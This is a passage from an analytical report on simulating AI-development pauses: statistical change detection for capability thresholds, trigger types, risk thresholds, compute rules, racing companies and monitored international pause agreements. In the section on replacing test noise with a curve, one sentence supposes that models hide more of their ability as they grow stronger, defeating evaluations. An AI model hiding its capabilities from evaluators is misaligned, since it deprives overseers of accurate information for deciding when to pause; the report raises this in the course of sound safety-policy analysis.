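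CUSUM works very well when the change is small and there are many observations. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the average shifts by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, which is too small to see in the data. CUSUM with a limit of 2 detects the shift after 60 observations. A limit of 1 would allow a faster reaction, but it causes a false alarm long before the shift.

A company in takeoff doesn't have 60 observations. The average delay for CUSUM is roughly the logarithm of the number of tests allowed per false alarm, divided by the information in each test. Here that is 4.6 divided by 2, or 2.3 tests. Testing at intervals adds half an interval on average, as *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out for AI systems in finance. The total delay is 2.8 months with monthly tests and just under three weeks with weekly tests, but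 weekly testing at the same limit allows more false alarms per year.

The formula assumes that capability jumps from 0.4 to 0.6 and stays there. In the five-test run, where capability follows Gan's path and errors are independent, CUSUM stops the company too early in only about 2 percent of runs, but it stops the company at month 16 in only about 20 percent. In the other 78 percent, the company is still developing after the month-16 test, and most of those runs pause at month 17, when capability is 0.75. A lower limit would trigger pauses sooner but bring back many of the false alarms.

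Xie and colleagues report that, for a given rate of false alarms, the older Shewhart chart has the highest chance of detecting a change at the moment it happens. CUSUM minimises the worst-case average delay, which is the wrong aim if a delay of two tests is as bad as never detecting the change. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) makes the same point about changes that are only worth detecting within a fixed window. Near the end of a fast takeoff, a simulated company may do better to act on its latest score, with a suitable margin, than to accumulate evidence.

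The *Shiryaev* procedure pools tests in a way that fits the cost-weighted rule directly. It keeps a running probability, p, that the change has already happened. Before each test it adds the chance ρ that the change happened since the last one, then updates on the score:

```
q = p + (1 − p) · ρ
p = q · e^evidence / (q · e^evidence + 1 − q)
```

Suppose ρ is 10 percent a month and every score happens to equal the true capability. In months 12 through 16, p is 0.2, 0.6, 2, 9.8 and 63 percent. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the company should pause once p reaches 10 percent. It therefore continues in month 15, and by the next test capability is 0.60.

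Shiryaev's method needs a prior distribution for when the change will occur. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that without one, the probability of a false alarm isn't well defined, and CUSUM's users have to use the average time between false alarms instead. A takeoff simulation can supply the prior because its many runs already produce a distribution of crossing dates. Modellers could then replace the constant 10 percent chance with one that rises as the forecast crossing gets closer.

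Acceleration has one benefit for the testers: the further capability climbs above the threshold, the more evidence each new test provides. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, adapt CUSUM to changes that keep growing, such as a new wave of infections. When the signal grows exponentially at rate θ per observation from a level μ, with error σ and a false-alarm rate α, the delay is approximately:

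```
delay = (1 / 2θ) · ln[(2σ² / μ²) · ln(1/α)]
```

If the signal is steady, cutting the false-alarm rate from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand doubles the delay in detecting that a threshold has been crossed. If the signal grows by half between tests, the same cut adds less than one test to the delay. But even one more test matters if it comes a month later, because the acceleration that makes the crossing obvious also takes the company well past the threshold.

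The adapted method is harder to program than ordinary CUSUM, which stores only the current total. With a growing signal, a new score can change the estimate of when the growth began, so Liang and colleagues recalculate over a window of recent observations. In one of their examples, the first two observations suggest that the change came with the second, but a very high third observation moves the estimate back to the first. The method also requires the rate of growth, which must be known in advance or estimated from the same few tests. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (2023) develops rules for cases in which nobody knows the growth precisely, such as debris approaching a satellite.

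A more basic problem is that all these methods look for a departure from normal conditions, and takeoff has no steady period before the threshold. Capability is already rising, and nothing in the scores marks the moment it passes 0.5. Fitting a growth curve to all the scores and reading off the current level suits the problem better. If the company knew the exact shape of Gan's curve and had to estimate only its position on it, the four tests from month 12 to month 15 would reduce the error in its month 15 estimate from 0.10 to about 0.07, assuming independent errors. If every test reads 0.10 too low, the fitted curve puts the company more than a month and a half behind its true position, and its month 15 estimate is about 0.13 too low, which is worse than using the latest score alone.

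## Fixed and probabilistic triggers

With a noisy score, chance partly decides when a pause begins, even though the rule itself is fixed. A modeller might call this a *probabilistic trigger*, but the name fits three other mechanisms just as well:

- A *noisy trigger* compares an imperfect test score with a fixed threshold.
- A *belief trigger* starts a pause once the estimated probability of danger reaches a set level, as in the cost-weighted rule for missed and false alarms.
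- A *compliance curve* gives the chance that the company really does pause by the time it reaches a given capability. It represents doubt about whether the company will keep its promise.
- A *random threshold* is one that a regulator deliberately picks by lot, so that nobody knows in advance where it lies.

In code, they look like this:

```
noisy trigger:      pause if F + error >= 0.5
belief trigger:     pause if Pr(F >= 0.5 | evidence) >= 0.10
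compliance curve:   pause if q(F) >= u,  u = one random number (0 to 1) per run
random threshold:   pause if F >= c,     c = one random threshold per run
```

Some of these can produce exactly the same runs. A test error that stays constant throughout a run has the same effect as moving the threshold, so it works like a random threshold. So does a compliance curve that rises with capability. The distinction matters when the modeller simulates a reform, because better tests reduce only the test error, while a law with penalties increases only a company's willingness to stop. A modeller who has put all the uncertainty into one curve can't simulate either reform.

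It is reasonable to doubt that developers would comply. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic could always revise its safety policy, although the policy was easy to read as binding. A compliance curve would rise with capability if the danger became harder to deny, but it could also fall, since a more capable model earns more money.

The modeller also has to choose how often the company decides whether to comply. If the chance of compliance is 50 percent and the program draws a new random number at each test, the company will have paused by the fourth test in 94 percent of runs. If the program draws once per run, the figure stays at 50 percent. When people doubt that a company will keep its promise to pause, they usually mean something closer to the single draw.

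### Replacing the noise with a curve

Under certain conditions, a modeller can leave out the scores entirely. A score reaches the threshold c when its error is at least c − F. If errors are normal, with standard deviation σ, the chance of that is:

```
Pr(alarm at this test) = Φ((F − c) / σ)
```

If errors are also independent, the chance of no alarm so far is the product of the chances of no alarm at each test. The program can then toss a weighted coin at every test and produce the same distribution of pause start times as a simulation with explicit scores.

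This probability applies per test rather than per month. In the earlier example with independent errors, monthly tests stopped the company too early in 60 percent of runs. Four tests a month would raise that to about 92 percent. If the error is the same at every test, the figure stays just under half however often the company tests. A modeller who copies the curve and then changes the testing schedule may therefore get a large effect solely from assuming independent errors.

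The curve also discards the evaluation score, which may matter later. If an evaluation reads too low throughout a run, the company pauses late, and it may also resume too early if it uses the same evaluation to decide when to resume. Drawing the pause at random from the curve leaves out this link, because there is no measurement error to carry over to the later decision. The curve can also have the wrong shape. If models hide more of their ability as they get stronger, the chance of an alarm may level off or even fall as capability rises.

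### Why the average pause misleads

Replacing an uncertain pause with its average can simulate a case that may never occur. If there is an even chance that a company pauses for 12 months or doesn't pause at all, a single run with a six-month pause matches neither outcome.

Suppose the pause comes at the start of takeoff, the research compute moves to safety, and the company later returns to its old pace. Gan's formula for a finite pause then gives:

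```
knowledge per month:       m = 0.0861 × 2.16 = 0.186
saving in first month:     v = 0.186 × 1.386 − 0.0024 = 0.255

effective length, 6 months:    (1 − e^(−0.186·6))  / 0.186 = 3.62
effective length, 12 months:   (1 − e^(−0.186·12)) / 0.186 = 4.80

cumulative hazard, 6 months:   1.386 − 3.62 × 0.255 = 0.463
cumulative hazard, 12 months:  1.386 − 4.80 × 0.255 = 0.160
```

| Policy | Average pause | Chance of catastrophe |
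|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0 months | 75% |
| Certain pause of 6 months | 6 months | 37% |
| Certain pause of 12 months | 12 months | 15% |
| Even chance of 12 months or none | 6 months | 45% |

An even chance of a twelve-month pause gives a 45 percent risk of catastrophe, the average of 75 percent in runs without a pause and 15 percent in runs with one. A certain six-month pause lowers the risk further, to 37 percent, because the first six months of a pause reduce it by 38 percentage points and the next six by only 22.

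The modeller has to calculate the probability of catastrophe for each run and then average those probabilities. Averaging the cumulative hazards first and converting that average to a probability also gives a wrong answer, 54 percent.

The error can also be in the opposite direction. If the pause starts at a capability of 0.8, where pausing does harm, a 50 percent chance of a 12-month pause leads to an 81 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 84 percent for a guaranteed six-month pause. Using the average pause length also obscures how often the lead is used up. If a rival needed eight months to catch up, the six-month pause would never use up the lead, but the 50 percent chance of a 12-month pause would do so in half the runs.

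### Fixed lines and changing beliefs

If a company publishes both a fixed threshold and its model's score, outsiders can easily check whether it should have paused. Investors and rivals can plan around the rule, and the company has less room to reinterpret it once a valuable model is at stake.

But a company can also keep using a model that is just below the threshold. In Gan's scenario, where the threshold is 0.5, such a model has a state hazard of about 5 percent a month, and the threshold doesn't limit how long the company may use it. A company may also have an incentive not to declare that it has crossed a threshold, if crossing one would require very costly protections or even a pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report that this incentive was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy in 2026.

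Real thresholds are not always as clear as a number in a program. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests aren't enough to show that the risk is high.

A belief trigger can use evidence that a single score leaves out, such as incidents, forecasts and expert judgement. It also sets a wider margin when the estimate is less accurate. If the rule is to pause at a 10 percent chance of a crossing, cutting the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.2 to 0.05 moves the pause from a capability of 0.24 (month 10.9) to 0.44 (month 14.3). A company that invests in better evaluations therefore gains more than three months of development, which it would not reliably get under a fixed threshold with no margin.

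The weakness of a probabilistic trigger is that somebody has to supply the probabilities. In the earlier example, a company with a forecast of 0.41 and a score of 0.50 carried on because it put the chance of a crossing at only 5 percent. An assessor who had forecast 0.47, with the same uncertainty, would put the chance at 30 percent and call for a pause, though neither has made an arithmetic mistake. Outsiders can't tell from the test result alone whether the company has kept its promise. They would also need to see the forecasts, preferably before the test.

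### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The policy literature contains the same disagreement, between capability thresholds and *risk thresholds*, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) is an early and careful account of the choice. One of its examples of a risk threshold is a rule that an AI system must not raise, by more than a certain number of percentage points, the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage.

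Other industries also set limits on the probability of harm. In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must be no more likely than one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a member of the public to face a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000. The AI Futures Project's example of a cap for AI companies is 1 percent existential risk a month, which allows each company about 11 percent a year. If an existential catastrophe killed everyone, a company at that cap would expose each person to more than a thousand times the British nuclear limit.

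Koessler and colleagues give several reasons to prefer risk thresholds. These thresholds are defined by harm, so a company doesn't have to stop for a harmless ability. The same limit can apply to cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas two capability thresholds may permit very different amounts of danger without anyone noticing. Companies also remain free to find cheaper protections, and the acceptable level of risk is set before anyone has an estimate to defend.

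The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. A threshold also gives a company less room to argue that a high estimate is acceptable, but more reason to produce a low one. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate separate steps of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the final figure.

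They recommend using risk thresholds and capability thresholds in sequence. A company first decides how much risk is too much. It then maps the ways a model could cause that harm and works out the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, which becomes the threshold for everyday decisions. Risk estimates should inform the choice but not determine it, and should be given more weight if they become more reliable. Training compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, so it serves as a first filter for which models need closer scrutiny.

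Converting risk to capability takes one line in a takeoff simulation, but the result depends heavily on the least certain input. The table converts Gan's risk ceiling of 0.0492 a month into the capability at which a full-speed company would first exceed it, holding constant the danger before any safety research.

| Productivity of safety research | Capability at which hazard reaches the ceiling |
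|---|---|
| Half the fitted value | 0.27 |
| Fitted value | 0.35 |
| Twice the fitted value | 0.62 |

A company that sets its threshold at 0.35 stops too late if research is half as productive as expected, and unnecessarily early if it is twice as productive. Companies therefore have good reason to recalculate capability thresholds during takeoff. Direct risk limits may be no easier to apply, because an assessor would also need to know how productive research is.

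*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that developers mostly use capability thresholds. It recommends making risk thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. Existing policies are often less specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer zero on quantifying its risk tolerance because its policy refers to "severe public safety risks" without giving a probability.

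Capability thresholds can be vague as well. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises thresholds that don't specify whether a novice or an expert is using the model. It also objects to measuring each new model against the previous generation of AI, since a series of small increases could then make an intolerable risk seem normal. In a simulation, such a relative threshold would move up every time a company releases a model.

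The 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should choose the threshold values alone. They also favoured several types of threshold, each with its own purpose.

### A speed limit that follows the evidence

A company may also know things that a regulator setting a belief trigger does not. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, prove that, under certain assumptions, a fairly simple rule handles this problem as well as any rule can.

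In the model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and its scale cannot be reduced. People learn which it is partly by scaling it up and partly by waiting. The company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more inclined to gamble, either because it captures an outsized share of the gains or because other people bear part of the harm. The regulator can tax or forbid any path the company could take.

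An *adaptive speed limit* is a cap on the scale at each date. The company may choose any scale up to the cap. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information, and updates it as evidence arrives. A pause is then a period in which the cap doesn't rise.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no rule has a better worst case than the speed limit, whatever the company might learn and however strong its appetite for risk. If the company has no private information, the regulator can't do better than it would by running the technology itself, so no rule can guarantee more than that. The speed limit guarantees this much because a company stays below the cap only when its private information is discouraging enough to outweigh its appetite for risk, and society, being more cautious, then gains from the delay too.

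The second theorem shows that, if the scale can take only finitely many values, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with this worst-case guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace, whatever happens in the meantime. The regulator therefore doesn't have to commit to the rule in advance, which is useful because developers often revise their policies.

Both theorems still hold if a harmful technology can become safe during a wait, perhaps through safety research, provided that making it safe doesn't get easier at larger scales. The regulator has to account for this possibility when choosing the cap.

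However, the guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in the regulator's beliefs. The model has one company and no foreign rival, and it assumes the regulator can observe the scale and enforce the cap perfectly. The theorems also don't support a fixed capability threshold, because the cap changes with the evidence. To simulate a changing cap, a modeller needs a second set of beliefs for the regulator and has to recalculate the cap from them at every step.

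### Thresholds chosen by lot

Making the threshold itself random might help. A theorem supports this, though it comes from a different problem. *Bayesian Optimal Stopping with Maximum Value Knowledge* (Kleer and Noordenbos, 2025) considers a seller who receives n offers one at a time and must accept or reject each on the spot. The seller knows the distribution of the highest offer but not how the offers relate to one another, and the paper assumes they are arranged in the worst possible way for the seller's rule.

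The best rule without randomness is to accept the first offer that reaches a fixed price. But in the worst case, an offer exactly at that price comes just before a much better one. If the price is random, the offers can't be set to exploit it so precisely. Kleer and Noordenbos prove that some randomised rule beats the best fixed one if the distribution of the highest offer is smooth at the best fixed price. If there are two offers and the highest follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the best fixed price guarantees an average of 0.37, while picking one of the two at random guarantees 0.50.

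The advantage of randomness shrinks quickly as the number of offers, n, grows. It is at most the average highest offer divided by n, so with 18 offers, one for each month of takeoff, it is at most 5.6 percent of that average. If the highest offer can take no more than n different values, randomness gives no advantage.

The theorem doesn't carry over directly, because a company in takeoff is trying to stop before a catastrophe, not to sell at a high price. Randomness can still help, because somebody who knows the threshold can arrange the evidence around it. Gan's equations don't include anyone who adjusts capability to get around the rule, and in them a random threshold does slight harm. With perfect detection and a 12-month pause that moves research compute to safety, the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent with a fixed threshold of 0.4 and 42 percent with a threshold drawn uniformly between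 0.2 and 0.6.

Two extra percentage points of risk might be acceptable if companies were likely to game a known threshold. If they delayed the pause from 0.4 to 0.5, the chance of catastrophe would be 51 percent. But the regulator would have to keep the number secret and prove afterwards that it hadn't changed it, and might have to defend stopping the industry at 0.2 because of a random draw.

### Forecasts and policy tests

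A forecast should include every source of chance the modeller believes in. For a pause, that normally means a noisy trigger with both shared and independent errors, and a single random draw per run for whether the company complies. The modeller should report the spread of results, because hardly any run will look like the average.

A fixed rule with full compliance is a better starting point for testing a policy. The simulation should still include test errors, since any real policy has to cope with them, but each policy should face the same random errors so that the comparison doesn't depend on luck. Belief triggers belong in such a test when the policy is itself a cap on risk, in which case the modeller also has to simulate the assessor's mistakes. A random threshold is worth testing only if the simulated company can respond to a known one.

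Mixing the two purposes produces numbers that are hard to use. Suppose a modeller thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a company will keep a promise to pause for 12 months at the start of takeoff. In Gan's scenario, the forecast chance of catastrophe is 57 percent, but a much weaker policy that everyone obeyed could give the same figure. The policy test gives 15 percent if the company keeps the promise and 75 percent if it doesn't, so each ten-point increase in the probability of compliance lowers the risk by six percentage points.

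## Pause rules compared in simulations

The AI Futures Project and Gan have both published simulations that compare ways of slowing takeoff. Their rules are simpler than an if-then commitment, with restrictions that begin at a chosen month, milestone or hazard level. The simulations leave out errors in capability tests, so they show what a pause rule would achieve if it worked as designed.

### Compute minimums and older research models

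In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project lists four options for the American government:

1. Pause all improvement of frontier models for a while, for instance by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. This is a stopgap that needs almost no preparation.
2. Set minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. Companies would have to publish the code and results of that safety research, so one that secretly used the compute to improve its models would be helping its competitors.
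3. Let companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Cap each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors.

The project would start with the easiest option and work towards the hardest, choosing either the second or the third but not both.

The project has run those two through the AI Futures Model. The minimum shares take effect when companies reach the Automated Coder milestone, so the rule's start depends on the state of the simulation. The rule leaves capability research with 5 percent of total compute, plus the equivalent of another 5 percent from safety research that also improves capabilities. It has no resumption condition, and the project keeps the minimum shares in force indefinitely when it compares starting dates.

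The AI Futures Project finds that the nine-month rule allows faster progress than the minimum shares at low capability and slower progress at high capability. The same pattern appears when the two rules are put into Gan's equations, with 10 percent of compute counted as capability research in the second row:

| Rule | Months from capability 0 to 0.5 | Months from 0.5 to 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
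| Full speed | 15.1 | 2.9 | 18.0 |
| Compute minimums | 24.5 | 3.7 | 28.2 |
| Nine-month-old research models | 19.6 | 6.0 | 25.6 |

The minimums add ten months, but less than one month of that falls in the dangerous upper half. The nine-month rule doubles the time spent in the upper half because the newest model is furthest ahead of the permitted one when progress is fastest.

The project is confident that aggressive slowing should begin by roughly the Automated Coder milestone, but warns against using that milestone as the trigger. By the time everyone agrees that companies have reached it, the companies may have passed more dangerous milestones. Starting earlier avoids this problem, but most of the extra time then comes before takeoff.

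### The ceiling controller

Gan simulates the fourth option with a *ceiling controller*, which slows development just enough to keep the monthly hazard at or below 0.0492. At each time step, the controller sets the pace of capability growth:

```
allowed pace = (0.0492 · e^S − h(F)) / k(F)
pace         = the smaller of allowed pace and full pace, but never below 0
x            = 0.50 · (pace / full pace)²
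s            = 0.55 − x
```

The first line subtracts the state hazard of the model in use from the hazard that the ceiling permits at the current level of safety knowledge, then uses the step hazard to convert the remainder into a pace. The third line calculates the share of compute that produces this pace. Research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, so half the pace needs a quarter of the compute. The rest of the research share goes to safety.

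If a company first becomes subject to the ceiling at a capability of 0.4, the model in use already accounts for 0.032 of the permitted hazard of 0.0492, and the remainder allows capability research at 56 percent of full pace. Research at that pace uses 15 percent of compute instead of 50, so safety research gets 40 percent instead of 5. As safety knowledge grows, the same ceiling allows faster development. If state hazard alone exceeds the ceiling, the controller halts capability research.

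The controller needs no separate trigger or resumption condition, because it recalculates the pace continuously. But it requires an assessor who always knows the exact hazard. Instead of using the controller, a company could obey a ceiling by moving compute from customers to safety research before it had to slow down.

### Six rules with a year's delay

To compare the rules fairly, Gan adjusts each one so that it delays the company by at most 12 months at any level of capability. The exception is a minimum share for safety research taken entirely from customers, which causes no delay. The next table shows by how many percentage points each rule lowers the chance of catastrophe, which is 75 percent at full speed. The last two columns give the range across ten versions of the safety technology, each refitted so that the chance at full speed stays at 75 percent. A minus sign means the rule makes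 catastrophe more likely.

| Rule | Original scenario | Worst version | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute minimums | 58.6 | 15.3 | 70.9 |
| Pause, research compute to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 67.8 |
| Safety minimum taken from customers | 29.1 | 7.4 | 43.7 |
| Pause, all compute to customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 16.7 |
| Ceiling | 10.5 | −24.5 | 73.7 |
| Old research models | 6.8 | −12.1 | 36.0 |

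The compute minimums here give 25 percent of compute to safety and, in the original scenario, 7.7 percent to capability research. Each pause lasts 12 months and starts at the best month for that version. In the original scenario, the pause that funds safety starts at month 1.5 and the other starts at month 10.

The ceiling does surprisingly badly for a rule that acts directly on danger. It has no effect until month 13.1 of what would have been an 18-month takeoff, and until then safety research gets its usual 5 percent of compute. By that point the company has accumulated a hazard of about 0.20. It then spends about 17 months at the ceiling, which adds roughly 0.83, compared with the 1.19 that full speed would have added over the rest of takeoff. The year's delay therefore removes less than a third of the remaining hazard, and the chance of catastrophe is still 64.5 percent.

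This is much worse than the 40 percent that the AI Futures Project guessed for its cap on risk. However, in addition to a slower pace, the project envisaged assessors rewarding companies for safer designs, better monitoring and withdrawing models that misbehave. The controller does not reward companies for any of these.

The ceiling performs even worse if safety research is less productive than expected. At half the fitted productivity, the delay is 25 months and the chance of catastrophe rises to 82 percent; at a quarter, the delay is 52 months and the chance is 95 percent. The company stays below the monthly limit but spends years close to it.

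Those percentages assume that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk when research is less productive. If Gan instead leaves the underlying dangers unchanged, halving productivity raises the full-speed risk to 93.5 percent, and the ceiling lowers it to 88.1 percent. The ceiling therefore reduces risk under this assumption but increases it under the first. The delay is far too long in both cases, at 25 or 33 months depending on the assumption. With a 36-month takeoff and half productivity, the ceiling barely changes the risk.

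Among the ten versions, the ceiling beats the compute minimums only when safety research becomes more productive as models improve or as compute grows. Both changes favour late research, which is what the ceiling provides. In the version where a fifth of safety compute also advances capability, as the AI Futures Project assumes, the ceiling raises the risk by 24 points. The controller then often has to send the freed compute to customers instead of safety research.

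The compute minimums and the pause that funds safety reduce risk in all ten versions, but even they depend on safety research working. If that research achieves nothing, the minimums raise the risk by 5.4 points and the rule on old models raises it by 16.8, since both keep dangerous models in use for longer. These rankings follow from the fitted scenario and the expert guesses behind it. Late slowing is less reliable than early safety research in most of the variations, so that finding has better support than any single percentage.

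### Racing companies

A simulation of one company can't show whether competitors would follow its example. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each choose a constant share of compute to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. If they avoid one, a single company wins a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a company's chance of winning.

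Each company compares the benefit of another month's delay with its cost. Under a rule that binds everyone, a month is worth waiting if it removes at least r of cumulative hazard, where r is the monthly discount rate. For a company in a race, the requirement is much higher:

```
common rule:      r                    = 0.25% a month
racing company:   N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π    = 8.3% a month
```

N is the number of companies, π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and κ measures how strongly the odds depend on arriving first. The discount rate is multiplied by three because each company counts only a third of the danger it creates. The other term, the chance of taking the prize from a rival, accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points.

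In the simulations, racing companies finish takeoff in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared rule that maximises their joint value would lengthen takeoff to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent. If the rule can delay takeoff by at most 12 months, the lowest chance it can achieve without extra safety research is 47 percent.

The 18 months are an input to the simulation. Gan assumes that the prize makes up half of the industry's value, then sets κ so that racing companies choose to spend 50 percent of their compute on capability research. With that κ, a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. No market data support either number. The simulation is more informative about how the companies respond to changes.

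If one company slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57 percent, achieving 27 percent of the improvement that the common rule would bring. An if-then commitment kept by a single company would probably be limited in the same way, although the simulated companies choose one pace for the whole takeoff and can't respond to a pause as it happens.

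Safety requirements alone don't remove the incentive to race. If all three companies have to spend 25 percent of their compute on safety, they put the remaining 75 percent into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed to the same requirement lowers it to 4 percent. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord includes safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it can lower the risk without slowing the race.

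In the model, the one way to slow the race without limiting speed is for every company to publish its capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and all would choose the common rule's pace. But the model leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read the findings.

When Gan refits the model to a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the common rule still helps, but the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 points to 21. The threshold for accepting a month's delay falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent. Companies that think the danger is moderate therefore gain less from agreeing on a pause, although each is more willing to slow down.

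### A foreign rival

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan tests the leader's rules against a follower that starts six months behind and never slows down. The table shows the chance that either country causes a catastrophe when only the leader follows a rule.

| Leader's rule | Either country, takeoff ends at first arrival | Part caused by the follower | Either country, follower continues to the end |
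|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, research compute to safety | 29% | 10% | 94% |
| Compute minimums, 5 percent for capability research | 41% | 31% | 86% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 18% | 96% |
| Old research models | 87% | 36% | 97% |
| Ceiling | 97% | 47% | 99% |

The ceiling lowers the leader's risk from 75 to 65 percent if the follower is ignored, but raises the combined risk from 80 to 97 percent when the follower is included. It slows the leader near the end of takeoff, which lets the follower get within a month and a half of catching up. Both then have very capable AI for many months, and the follower's has had much less safety research. An early pause avoids this because the follower's capability is still low during the pause, and the leader moves quickly through the dangerous levels afterwards.

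The first column of results assumes that the danger from both countries ends when either one completes takeoff, for example because the winner can protect the world from the other's AI. Gan offers no evidence that the winner could do this. If the follower's takeoff continues to completion anyway, even the best rule in the table leaves an 86 percent risk, and the choice between rules matters much less than the follower's safety research. In a similar run with 7.7 percent for capability research, making the follower's safety research as productive as the leader's lowers the risk from 90 to 51 percent.

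### How long both countries can pause

A mutual pause removes the danger of being overtaken as long as both countries comply. If takeoff ends at the first arrival, a 12-month mutual pause lowers the combined risk to 27 percent and a 24-month one lowers it to 7 percent. But the time a cheating follower needs to catch up, which Gan calls the agreement's clock, falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years because compute keeps growing.

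To find out when the clock stops an agreement, Gan gives each country a payoff for each outcome. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5, a successful secret advance 3.2, an open race 1.0, and continued waiting while the other side advances 0.6. Inspectors detect cheating at an average rate of m times a month, and the honest country then resumes development. The agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, at a price that both countries will pay:

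```
deterrence:   m >= ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w  =  0.383 / w
price:        m <= (2.5 − 1.0) / 27                   =  0.056
```

Here w is the response time in months and 27 is the cost of monitoring per unit of m. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level at month 18.9, after which the countries would rather race than pay for adequate inspections.

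A 32 percent chance of discovering cheating in time is enough to deter it, because cheating gains only 0.7 over compliance if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails. But a country that cheats anyway, perhaps because it values the outcomes differently, would succeed 68 percent of the time.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
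| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The honest country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| Equal countries, with a 12-month advance decisive | 12.4 |
| Same six-month gap, but the follower has equal compute | Never |
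| Takeoff lasts 36 months | 19.1 |

The proposed pause lasts 36 months. At half the monitoring cost, the planned restart sets the limit of 31.8, because a cheater could no longer catch up before then. Verified safety research helps by making cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, but it doesn't change how fast a cheater could catch up.

The date depends heavily on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. Survival is worth 1 and full strategic control 4, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. The simulated risks are 2.3 percent for a 36-month mutual pause and 80 percent for a race. If the game uses these risks instead, the leader at first would not resume development after catching a cheater, so its threat to do so isn't credible. The threat becomes credible at month 6.1, once safety research has made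 a race more survivable, and cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, cooperation ends almost immediately.

The game also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive defeat. In the simulation, a leader that waited out all 36 months would be overtaken but still finish takeoff first, at month 39.6. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

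*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan includes a five-year pause, far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. The two aren't directly comparable, because Plan A pauses at roughly the level of top human experts, while Gan's example pauses near the start of takeoff. Still, a simulation of such a pause should recalculate the response time every month and end the agreement when either country would do better without it, instead of assuming that the pause lasts for the treaty's full term.

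### Thresholds based on breakout time

The same calculation can set the threshold. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was meant to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. Some advocates of an AI pause want a similar rule that would let developers keep a model only if a violator starting from it would need two or three years to reach dangerous capability. They expect such estimates to be very uncertain and want the actual time to be at least one year even if the estimate is badly wrong.

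Gan's equations imply that this would be a very strict rule. The next table shows how long a secret program would need to complete takeoff, starting from models at a capability of 0. The program's compute is a fraction of what the leader would normally use for capability research, and keeps growing during the pause.

| Compute of the secret program | Cheats at once | After one year | After two years |
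|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the leader's | 18 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| One quarter | 27 months | 18 months | 11 months |
| One sixteenth | 37 months | 27 months | 18 months |

A program with as much compute as the leader always has a breakout time of less than two years, even at the Automated Coder milestone. A program with a quarter of that compute has a breakout time of at least two years at first, but less than two years after a year's pause. From a threshold of 0.5, the smaller program would need only about five months.

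A fixed capability threshold therefore can't guarantee a fixed breakout time while compute or algorithms improve. The authorities would have to restrict chips more tightly as the pause went on, or lower the threshold and withdraw models they had allowed. A simulation then has to recalculate the threshold during the pause as well as before it, and let U, the capability of the strongest model in use, fall when the threshold does.

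## How accurate capability evaluations are

To replace the illustrative test error of 0.1 with a realistic one, a modeller needs to know how large the error is, whether tests overestimate or underestimate capability, and whether the same error will recur in the next test. Much of the evidence comes from software, maths and physics, where a computer can check the answers.

### The error in a time horizon

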